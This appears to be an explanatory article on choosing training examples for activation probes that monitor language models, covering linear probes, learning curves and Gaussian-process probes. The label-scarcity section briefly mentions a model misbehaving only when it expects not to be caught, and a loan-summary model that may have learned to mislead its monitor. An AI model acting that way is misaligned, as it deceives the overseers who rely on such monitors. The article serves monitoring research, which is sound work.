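# Active few-shot learning for probes on model activations: how to choose the examples to label

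## What is a probe, and what does it mean to choose its training examples?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and estimates whether some concept is present. For instance, it might estimate whether a conversation concerns a dangerous situation or whether an assistant's reply is deceptive. The probe is trained on labelled examples, while the network stays unchanged. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to label, so that a classifier reaches a given quality with fewer labels. Active few-shot learning for probes applies these methods when only about ten to a few hundred examples will be labelled. The practical question is whether choosing examples deliberately produces a better probe than drawing the same number at random.

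Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what image-recognition networks compute at each layer. Developers now also use probes to monitor models. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes when answering. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe takes about a million times less computation than a second language model used as the monitor. Google has deployed probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Google drew on for this deployment.

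The idea of actively choosing a probe's training examples goes back at least to *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced a probe that keeps a probability distribution over classifiers, instead of a single classifier as an ordinary probe does. This distribution provides a measure of the probe's uncertainty, and an obvious use for that measure is to decide which examples to label next. The paper did not test this use, but its conclusion lists it as future work: "we plan to explore active few-shot learning and distributionally robust probing."

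### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 entries, so a conversation of 500 tokens yields a 500 by 4,096 table of numbers at each layer. Before training a simple probe, researchers have to choose a layer and a way to reduce the many token vectors to one.

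The best layer depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours on the same model. Layer 12 worked best for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex concepts take more layers to form. This is plausible, but three behaviours, each with a different dataset, are weak evidence for it.

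Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. The simplest method averages them. Others keep only the last token, take the maximum, or compute a weighted average with weights the probe learns, called attention pooling. A linear probe gives the same score whether one averages the activations and then scores the average, or scores each token and then averages the scores. McKenzie and colleagues found last-token pooling poor at detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Bajwa and Poesio found it the best choice for sycophancy, because their sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. There is some reason to prefer plain averaging when labels are few, because it adds no parameters to learn and was the strongest method on small training sets in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison.

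From here on, x stands for the single pooled activation of one example, and d for its number of entries.

### Two linear probes

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and finds w and b by minimising

Σᵢ [ −yᵢ log p(xᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ] + λ‖w‖²,

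where yᵢ is 1 if example i shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets how heavily. Small training sets make this term indispensable. If some w and b separate the two classes perfectly, doubling both improves the fit, doubling them again improves it further, and without the penalty there is no best answer to find.

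The mean-difference probe skips the optimisation. It takes the average activation of the positive examples, μ₊, and the average of the negative ones, μ₋, and uses

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark named this method mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). It has no λ to tune, but it ignores how the activations spread around their means. Suppose activations vary a lot with text length, and the positive examples happen to be slightly longer. The difference between the means will then point partly towards length. Logistic regression is fitted to separate the individual examples, so with enough of them it can learn to discount that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between a direction built from class means alone and one fitted to all the training activations.

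A standard correction multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activation entries vary together. For Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Twenty labelled examples give an estimate of the within-class covariance with rank at most 18, which is too low for the matrix to have an inverse. With so few labels, one must either regularise the estimate heavily or do without it.

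### Twenty labels in 4,096 dimensions

The trouble with the covariance matrix is one symptom of having too few labels for the number of parameters. A linear probe on this model has 4,097 parameters. With twenty labeled examples, requiring a score of +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative gives twenty linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. Barring coincidences among the activations, these equations can be solved for all 1,048,576 possible assignments of labels, including random ones, and the solutions for each assignment form a 4,077-dimensional space. A perfect fit to twenty examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

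Fitting the first twenty examples also doesn't determine how the probe should classify a twenty-first. One can add an equation that makes its score positive, or one that makes it negative, and still satisfy the first twenty. Thomas Cover studied this in 1965 under the name ambiguous generalisation: a new point is ambiguous if the labels already fitted allow it to have either label. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) revisits the idea. In Cover's setting, where the points have no special arrangement and every separable labelling is equally likely, a new point almost always stays ambiguous until the number of labels exceeds about twice the number of adjustable weights, which would be more than 8,000 labels here.

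The problem is less severe for real activations, because they have structure. If the data lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions, that smaller number replaces d in the count. But perfect separability is still common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of regularised logistic probes, tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The optimiser did not always converge, so the figure of 152 is approximate.

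What picks one direction out of the many is the regularisation, together with the examples themselves. Setting the derivative of the logistic-regression objective with respect to w to zero gives

w = (1/2λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − p(xᵢ)) xᵢ.

The weight vector w is a weighted sum of the labelled activations, with each activation multiplied by the gap between its label and the probability that the probe assigns to it. The mean-difference probe also uses a weighted sum, with equal weights within each class. With twenty labels, w must lie in the space spanned by those twenty activations, which has at most twenty dimensions out of 4,096. If part of the direction that marks the concept lies outside this space, tuning the probe cannot recover it. This is the basic reason the choice of examples matters, but it is not enough to determine which twenty to label.

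### Why labels are scarce

Labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts developers most want to monitor, so developers train most probes for these concepts on synthetic text (Checkervarty, 2026, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*). One cause is that the behaviour itself is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a model that seldom misbehaves, or does so only when it expects not to be caught. Its developers might have thousands of ordinary transcripts but only one to three verified cases of misconduct.

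Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deception is also hard to label, even with the transcript, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to bring about. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions biased by nationality and penalised any explicit mention of nationality, and the model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to mislead the monitor or a habit with no plan behind it, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which. It is similarly unclear whether a model is being deceptive when it has been instructed to play a liar. The label is also unclear when a prompt changes what the model takes to be true, since a false statement may then be honest. To decide such a case, a researcher has to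 rerun the model in altered versions of the scenario, so labelling a single example can require a small experiment.

Dangerous advice is easier to define but still slow to label. Checkervarty counts a reply as harmful if following it could plausibly injure someone. For that concept and one other, two language-model judges had to agree with the intended label, and 30–40% of the samples were then checked by hand. Kramár and colleagues point out that malicious cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, so a labeller needs to know the field.

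Some datasets get clean labels by leaving out difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence in the rating, and discarded every example with a middling rating or low confidence. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the borderline examples that many selection rules are designed to pick. A test of active learning on such data is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on raw conversations.

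### The active-learning loop

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes the usual setup: a pool of unlabelled examples, a labelled set that grows, and a budget that limits its size. For a probe, the procedure is as follows.

1. Label a few examples to begin with, often drawn at random.
2. Train the probe on the labelled set.
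3. Compute the probe's score for every example left in the pool.
4. Apply a selection rule to choose the next example or batch. A simple rule takes the examples whose predicted probability is closest to one half.
5. Obtain labels for the chosen examples and move them into the labelled set.
6. Retrain the probe and return to step 3, until the budget is spent.

The first examples are hard to choose because no trained probe exists yet to guide the choice. This is the cold-start problem. Xia and colleagues describe using a language model to label or write a starting set, but the researcher must then decide how far to trust those labels.

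Because training a probe leaves the language model's weights unchanged, the model processes each example once and its stored activations can be reused in every round. If each round also updated those weights, the whole pool would have to go through the model again. For 100,000 conversations on Llama-3.1-8B, storing one pooled activation each at 16 bits per number takes about 0.8 gigabytes. A laptop can score that pool with a single matrix-vector product in well under a second, so retraining after every new label is feasible. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk for probes that use a single layer. Storing activations helps less for probes that need every token, because at 500 tokens per conversation the same pool takes about 400 gigabytes. This is another reason to favour fixed pooling.

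Choosing a probe's settings, such as its layer, can also use up labels outside the loop. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 mean-difference probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one at each of its 80 layers for each of six training sets, and picked the best layer for each set by its performance on a labelled dataset. This is ordinary when labels are plentiful, but someone with forty labels cannot spare many of them to compare 80 layers. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance for their main results, reasoning that nobody with only a handful of positive examples could hold some back for tuning.

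### The random baseline and AUROC

To test whether a selection rule helps, we compare it with a random baseline, which is the same probe trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. If any of these three conditions differs, the rule may do better for reasons unrelated to its choice of examples, such as a larger pool or a better-tuned probe. A single random draw of twenty examples may be lucky, so the baseline should be an average over many draws.

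The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, three positive and four negative examples form twelve pairs, and a probe that ranks ten of them correctly has an AUROC of 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so one can use it to compare logistic regression, whose scores have a natural threshold at zero, with the mean-difference probe, whose raw scores have none.

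Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with mean-difference probes on test data unlike the training data. With mean pooling, logistic regression scored 0.774 on high-stakes conversations and the mean-difference probe scored 0.737. For sycophancy, the best probe was a mean-difference probe, which scored 0.879. Both concepts had at least a thousand training examples per class, so these results don't show which method is better with twenty labels.

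A probe can have a good AUROC and still be a weak monitor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when they set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones.

By this measure, Wang and colleagues found that their Gaussian-process probe performed about as well as an ordinary linear probe. On images of simple coloured shapes, both needed as few as ten labelled examples for the easier concepts. They did not choose those examples for their usefulness, so the result is about how the two probes learn from the labels they are given. Any advantage the Gaussian-process probe has in active learning would have to come from choosing better examples to label.

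## How many labels does a probe need when they are drawn at random?

The number of labels a selection rule can save depends on how many the probe needs when they are drawn at random. The random baseline's learning curve shows this by plotting the probe's AUROC against its number of labelled training examples. Choosing forty examples well could help a lot if the curve is still climbing steeply at forty labels, but no rule can add much if the curve is already flat there.

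Checkervarty measured such curves for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that would harm someone, and replies that do what the user asked (instruction-following). The instruction-following probe needed about seven times as many examples as the other two, mostly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help it recognize other kinds.

### Three learning curves

The fourteen test sets hold 6,462 conversations. Four test for high-stakes situations, one each in chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues and tool calls by an AI agent. Another four test for harmful replies. The remaining six test instruction-following, and each covers one kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

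Four language models wrote synthetic training conversations from a prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. At each training size from 10 to 590, Checkervarty drew random subsets (usually eight) with equal numbers of positives and negatives, trained a linear probe on each, and averaged the scores. The probes used activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an openly available model. Another experiment used what the paper calls real samples for training. These come from the same sources as the test sets, although some contain templated or rewritten replies. The table gives the mean AUROC, and the synthetic rows are averaged over the four language models that wrote the conversations.

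| Concept | Training examples | 10 | 30 | 80 | 110 | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | synthetic | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 (590) |
| High-stakes | real | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 (590) |
| Harmful | synthetic | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 (590) |
| Harmful | real | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 (170) |
| Instruction | synthetic | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 (590) |
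| Instruction | real | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 (300) |

The probe for harmful replies gains about 0.2 between 10 and 30 examples and very little after 110. The instruction-following probe is barely better than guessing at 10 examples and is still improving at the end of its range. It improves more slowly but can reach the same score as the others. When Checkervarty trained probes by cross-validation on the test distributions themselves, all three concepts reached about 0.98.

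The order was the same on three smaller models. For high-stakes probes on those models, increasing the number of synthetic examples from 10 to 110 gave 78–88% of the gain from increasing it to 590. For instruction-following probes, it gave 40% of that gain on Qwen3-8B and 33% on Mistral-NeMo-12B. On Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-following probes hardly learned the concept.

These curves show somewhat better performance than a developer with few labels would get. Every draw was balanced between the classes, whereas a random draw from raw conversations may contain almost no positives. Training also stopped when performance on a separate labelled set stopped improving. For the synthetic curves, that set held between 290 and 1,908 conversations, which a developer with forty labels in total would not have.

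### The half-gain size

To compare curves that start and end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

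Most developers would want more than half of the gain. Solving the same equation for 90% of the gain gives n = 9^(1/k) × m, which is three times the half-gain size if k = 2 and nine times if k = 1. If the half-gain size is 22, reaching 90% therefore takes 66 or 198 examples, and if it is 164, reaching 90% takes 492 or 1,476.

Individual fits are also imprecise, because each has four parameters and only five to seven training sizes to fit. On a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for the half-gain size m spans more than a factor of ten. The medians and the breakdown of what affects m are more reliable. Across 383 curves, the choice of test set accounted for 42–45% of the variance in log m, and most of that came from the test set's concept. The writer of the synthetic data, the model being probed and the amount of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%,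 so a developer can't change m much by switching models or prompts. About half of the variance is unexplained, and a good part of that is noise from the random draws.

### Why instruction-following needs more

One possible explanation is that instruction-following has six test sets to cover and the others have four. Checkervarty checked this with a coverage test. Each training conversation's kind is the test set it comes from or resembles. For every test set, Checkervarty measured learning curves for probes trained on only that test set's kind, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind, then summarised the results with three statistics.

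- R is the half-gain size of the whole mixture divided by that of the own kind. If R is 1, an example of any kind is as useful as one of the right kind. If R equals the number of kinds, K, only examples of the right kind help.
- G is the fraction of the mixture's AUROC gain that survives when the own kind is removed.
- T, for transfer, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the other kinds in the same training data. It needs no learning curves and no test set.

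R should be 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than guessing (T = 0.5). Checkervarty draws a straight line between those two points:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

Nothing in this formula is fitted to data. For instruction-following with real examples, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. For harmful replies, K is 4 and T is 0.75, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.5. For high-stakes situations, K is 4 and T is 0.87, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.13 = 1.8. The next table compares these with the measured values. The measured values are medians, so the measured R is not exactly the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.

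| Concept | Training examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | G | T | R, formula | R, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | synthetic | 7 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| High-stakes | real | 12 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | synthetic | 7 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmful | real | 9 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction | synthetic | 11 | 117 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
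| Instruction | real | 17 | 75 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Within a single kind, the three concepts are about equally easy to learn, with half-gain sizes of 7 to 17 examples. They differ in how well a probe generalizes to a kind missing from its training examples. A high-stakes probe trained without doctor–patient dialogues does nearly as well on them as one trained with them. An instruction-following probe trained without one kind of failure loses a third to a half of its gain on that kind. Checkervarty estimates that this difference in generalization accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other concepts on synthetic examples, and 66% on real ones.

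The formula is accurate enough for planning a labeling budget. Its estimate is within a factor of two of the measured R on twelve of fourteen test sets with real examples and eight of thirteen with synthetic ones. But for synthetic dialogues in which the assistant answers an earlier question again, it gives 3.1 when the measured value is 32. It also doesn't correctly rank the test sets within a concept. For instruction-following, a developer who computed T from synthetic text alone would have underestimated the number of labels needed by almost half, because the synthetic kinds transferred to each other much better than the real ones did.

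Two of Checkervarty's other experiments also suggest that the kind of example matters more than the number. When the prompt described a single test set, the median half-gain size for instruction-following fell from about 100 to 38. When the prompt gave only the definition of the concept and one example, the instruction-following probe averaged only 0.71 with 590 conversations. With one of the four writers, the score fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

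### Can the activations predict the need?

The directions of the kinds in activation space did not show whether the kinds could substitute for each other as training data. Checkervarty computed a mean-difference direction for each kind and used the participation ratio to measure how many independent directions there were. The ratio was between 3.4 and 4.0 for all three concepts, out of a possible 5 for instruction-following (one of its kinds had too few examples) and 4 for the others. The kinds of high-stakes conversation were therefore as close to perpendicular as the kinds of instruction failure, even though only the high-stakes kinds were nearly interchangeable as training data.

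In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on one kind of example can classify another kind well even if the directions for the two kinds overlap only slightly. Suppose the two classes of one kind have means 10 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction, and a probe trained on another kind has a direction at 78 degrees to the line between those means (a cosine of 0.2). Along the probe's direction, the means are still 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 if the scores are normally distributed. In Checkervarty's data, the direction from one kind classified synthetic examples of the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.82 for instruction-following.

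Looking different in activation space is a poor sign that a kind of example needs its own labels. Selection rules that spread labels over different-looking parts of the pool, as clustering rules do, may therefore label examples the probe doesn't need.

Checkervarty also tried to predict the half-gain size of each test set from 118 properties of its activations and a few simple controls such as its size. The properties included how well separated the classes were, how many principal components a classifier needed, and how fast a probe learned from the test distribution itself. None predicted it better than the average for the concept. The best had a typical error of a factor of 2.4, against 1.9 for the concept average. With 118 candidates and only fourteen test sets, a correlation as strong as the best one's could easily arise by chance. The test set on unjustified refusals was the easiest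 by every measure of difficulty, yet it had the third-largest half-gain size.

Comparing T with the concept average is unfair in one respect, because nobody knows the average for a new concept until someone has measured its learning curves. T does improve on a guess that ignores the concept, since it is off by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 and the guess is off by a factor of about 3.2. But a developer starting on a new concept should expect to learn how many labels it needs mostly by watching the learning curve.

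### How quickly the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a probe's weight vector changes from one random training set to the next. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to separate examples of a concept from random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed and varied the number of random ones, N. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that the variance of the vector, summed over its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N.

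For the mean-difference probe, this is because the average of N independent activations has 1/N the variance of a single activation, and the other average doesn't change. Logistic regression is harder to analyse but follows the same law when N is large.

They tested the law on image, tabular, text and image-and-text models. At each sample size N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 vectors on fresh random samples and measured the variance between them, then repeated this ten times. The curve a/N + b fit the results well. For logistic regression on one layer of BERT, a small language model, the fit was 4.02/N + 0.121, which gives a variance of 0.52 at N = 10, 0.16 at N = 100 and 0.13 at N = 300. Beyond about 33 examples, b is larger than a/N, the part that more examples would reduce.

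The theorem has no such floor, so b may only mean that the variance falls more slowly than 1/N over this range. For the mean-difference probe on the same layer, the fitted floor was practically zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend that estimator for finding a stable direction, but note that their analysis does not determine which method classifies best. A stable direction can still partly reflect text length, and would then do so consistently across samples.

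The experiment resembles a project with a few positives and plentiful negatives. In a further test, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead, and the vectors again became steadier with more examples. If the 1/N law holds for both positives and negatives, halving the variance requires doubling the labels, which means 20 more at a budget of 20 and 200 more at a budget of 200. Labels therefore help most at the start, however they are chosen.

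### Which probes learn fastest from few labels

Checkervarty's half-gain sizes are for probes that use softmax pooling, which scores every token and takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more. McKenzie and colleagues' comparison favoured plain averaging on small training sets, and found that softmax and attention pooling both needed a minimum amount of data to perform best. Extra parameters can't fully explain this, because a softmax probe has no more of them than an averaging probe. But for both softmax and attention probes, training also has to determine which tokens to emphasise from the same few labels. A developer who uses plain averaging may therefore get better results at 10 or 30 examples than Checkervarty's curves suggest, though nobody seems to have run that comparison on the same three concepts.

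McKenzie and colleagues also found that as few as 32 labels from the deployment setting noticeably improved a probe already trained on synthetic text. The synthetic training still helped with 256 real labels, but its benefit shrank as real labels were added. This matters for tests of active learning because a probe that starts from synthetic text has already made some of the early gains that might otherwise be credited to a selection rule.

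Telling the model what to look for can also reduce the number of labels a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained logistic-regression probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. In one version, they added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probed the activation of the final token. This prompted probe was the most data-efficient method overall, and its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest with the fewest examples. However, it requires the model to process the text again with the question attached, whereas an ordinary probe adds almost no computation.

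With so few labels, prompting a model may work better than training a probe. Tillman and Mossing found that asking GPT-4o the question, with no labels, was a strong baseline, and that probes outperformed it only with enough training data. Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and for harassment and violence more examples tended to make them worse. Tillman and Mossing did little to optimise the prompts, so this baseline could probably be stronger.

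Changing how the activations are represented has been less successful. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, so if the dictionary already contains the concept of interest, a handful of labels might be enough to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, using twenty training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. For each task, they used validation scores to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Adding probes on sparse-autoencoder features to the options did not improve average performance at any training size.

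Their procedure was realistic about labels because it took the validation examples from the training set. With 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time and trained on the rest. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation. Choosing the best candidate with such small validation sets is unreliable, so selection errors could have hidden a modest advantage for the new features. Anyone with twenty labels would face the same difficulty.

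Tillman and Mossing reported more favourable results for sparse autoencoders, but mainly with larger training sets and when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried that variant on 60 of their tasks. It beat last-token probes on 19.6% of them, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use all the tokens, through attention pooling. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from using more tokens.

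### Where choosing examples could help

Checkervarty's results roughly limit how much any selection rule could improve on random drawing. If we take 0.98 as the best achievable AUROC, random drawing from the real examples falls short of it by the following amounts.

| Concept | Gap at 10 labels | Gap at 30 labels | Gap at 80 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Harmful | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
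| Instruction | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A selection rule will close only part of each gap, so for high-stakes situations and harmful replies it is useful only below about 80 labels. Beyond that, the curve is nearly flat, and the likely gains are about as large as the variation between random draws. Checkervarty puts the standard error of a step between neighbouring training sizes at 0.005 to 0.01 with eight draws, which implies that single draws differ by roughly 0.01 to 0.02. For instruction-following, a selection rule could help up to a few hundred labels.

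The gaps are largest at 10 labels, but the probe's own scores are then of little use for choosing examples. For instance, the scores of an instruction-following probe with an AUROC of 0.58 barely indicate which examples are difficult for it. Rules that rely on these scores are probably most promising from a few tens of labels, when the probe has learned something but still improves noticeably with more labels.

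The gaps also depend on no kind being scarce in the pool, so they may leave out the largest savings. In Checkervarty's instruction-following data the six kinds were about equally common, so random drawing supplied enough of each. If one kind made up only 5% of the pool, random drawing would need about 340 labels to collect 17 examples of it, the median half-gain size for a single kind of real instruction failure. A rule that could find those examples directly would save most of those labels. For high-stakes situations the same rule would save very little, because a probe trained without the rare kind still makes about 95% of the gain.

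## How does a Gaussian-process probe know what it does not know?

A linear probe may give an example a probability of 0.5 either because it is a borderline case on which well-informed people disagree or because the training set contained nothing like it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. In a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit, and showing them more fruit would hardly have changed that. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but a few more examples would settle the question.

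The doubt about fruit is aleatory uncertainty, which exists because the concept is fuzzy and which more labels do not remove. The doubt about blickets is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few labels. Someone choosing examples to label would prefer those with epistemic uncertainty, but a single classifier gives 0.5 in both cases. A distribution over classifiers can separate them. The uncertainty is aleatory if nearly all plausible classifiers give an example about 0.5, and epistemic if half of them give it nearly 0 and half nearly 1.

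### A Beta distribution for one activation

For a single activation x, let g be the unknown probability that its label is positive. The Gaussian-process probe starts with a Beta distribution over g, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that behave like counts of positive and negative labels. Wang and colleagues set both parameters to the same small number, e. If e is below 1, most of the probability lies near g = 0 and g = 1, which suits a concept where most examples are clear cases. If e is 1, every value of g is equally likely, and if e is above 1, the distribution peaks at g = 0.5.

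A positive label changes Beta(e, e) into Beta(e + s, e), and a negative label changes it into Beta(e, e + s), where s is the strength of a label. Ordinary Bayesian counting uses s = 1. Wang and colleagues used e = 0.1 and s = 5 in their probing experiments, so each label counted as five ordinary labels.

A label on one conversation should also affect the predictions for similar conversations. Beta distributions offer no convenient way to do this, but Gaussian distributions do. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, worked out how to translate from one to the other. Their method rests on a standard fact about the Gamma distribution, which is a distribution over positive numbers. If t₊ and t₋ are independent Gamma variables with shape parameters a and b, then t₊/(t₊ + t₋) follows Beta(a, b). Writing f₊ and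 f₋ for the logarithms of t₊ and t₋ gives

g = t₊ / (t₊ + t₋) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₊ − f₋))).

This is the logistic function that an ordinary linear probe uses, with f = f₊ − f₋ as the score.

The remaining step is to treat f₊ and f₋ as Gaussian. Milios and colleagues do this by moment matching, which replaces each Gamma variable with the exponential of a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. A Gamma variable with shape a has mean a and variance a. The exponential of a Gaussian with mean m and variance u has mean exp(m + u/2) and variance (exp(u) − 1) exp(2m + u). Equating the two pairs gives

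u = log(1 + 1/a) and m = log a − u/2.

With e = 0.1 and s = 5, the Gamma variable takes only two shapes before and after a single label. The next table compares the matched Gaussian with the exact mean and variance of the variable's logarithm.

| Shape | Matched mean | Matched variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no label of this kind) | −3.50 | 2.40 | −10.42 | 101.4 |
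| 5.1 (one label of this kind) | 1.54 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.22 |

The match is good for shape 5.1 but very poor for shape 0.1. Milios and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not perfect" for small shapes. The exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts 64% of its probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1, while the approximation puts only 4% there, so the probe's actual prior favors clear-cut labels much less than Beta(0.1, 0.1) does. Wang and colleagues recommend plotting the approximate distribution and adjusting the parameter until it has the intended shape.

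### Two Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel define it. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so it determines how much an observation at one point shifts the estimate at the other.

The probe models f₊ and f₋ as two independent Gaussian processes with the same constant mean m and the same kernel. To reproduce the prior at every single activation, m has to be −3.50 and k(x, x) has to equal v = log(1 + 1/e) = 2.40. Labels then enter as made-up measurements, or pseudo-observations. A positive label at x becomes two of them:

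- f₊(x) measured as 1.54, with noise variance 0.18;
- f₋(x) measured as −3.50, with noise variance 2.40.

A negative label swaps the two. Since everything is now Gaussian, the standard formulas for Gaussian-process regression give the updated distribution exactly. A conventional Gaussian-process classifier models the yes-or-no labels directly, so it has no exact solution and needs a slower iterative approximation.

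For a query x, let k be the vector of kernel values between x and the labelled activations, and K the matrix of kernel values among the labelled activations. Let y₊ and y₋ hold the pseudo-observations of the two processes, and let N₊ and N₋ be diagonal matrices of their noise variances. Then f(x) is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ[(K + N₊)⁻¹(y₊ − m) − (K + N₋)⁻¹(y₋ − m)],

variance = 2v − kᵀ[(K + N₊)⁻¹ + (K + N₋)⁻¹]k.

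The second quantity is the latent variance. With 200 labels, the calculation involves two 200 by 200 matrices, so a laptop can refit the probe in a few milliseconds after each new label.

The probe needs both processes because their noise differs, so one is not the mirror image of the other. N₊ and N₋ also depend on the labels, so from the second label onwards the latent variance depends on the labels as well as on which examples were labelled. In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, every measurement has the same noise, and the variance depends only on where the measurements were made.

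### The cosine kernel

Wang and colleagues use a kernel based on the angle between activations:

k(x, x′) = v (x·x′ + 1) / (√(‖x‖² + 1) √(‖x′‖² + 1)).

The fraction in this formula is the cosine between the two activations after a 1 is appended to each. The extra entry has the same role as the constant b in a linear probe. From here on, c stands for this cosine, so k(x, x′) = vc.

Both the preprint and the published version have ‖x‖ + 1 under the square roots. This must be a misprint for ‖x‖² + 1, because the printed formula makes k(x, x) equal v only for activations of length 0 or 1. For an activation of length 10, k(x, x) would be 9.2v, and the prior would no longer match the Beta distribution.

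With this kernel, the probe is a distribution over linear probes. Before any labels arrive, drawing a function f at random is the same as drawing d weights and a constant b independently from a Gaussian with variance 2, and computing

f(x) = √v (w·x + b) / √(‖x‖² + 1).

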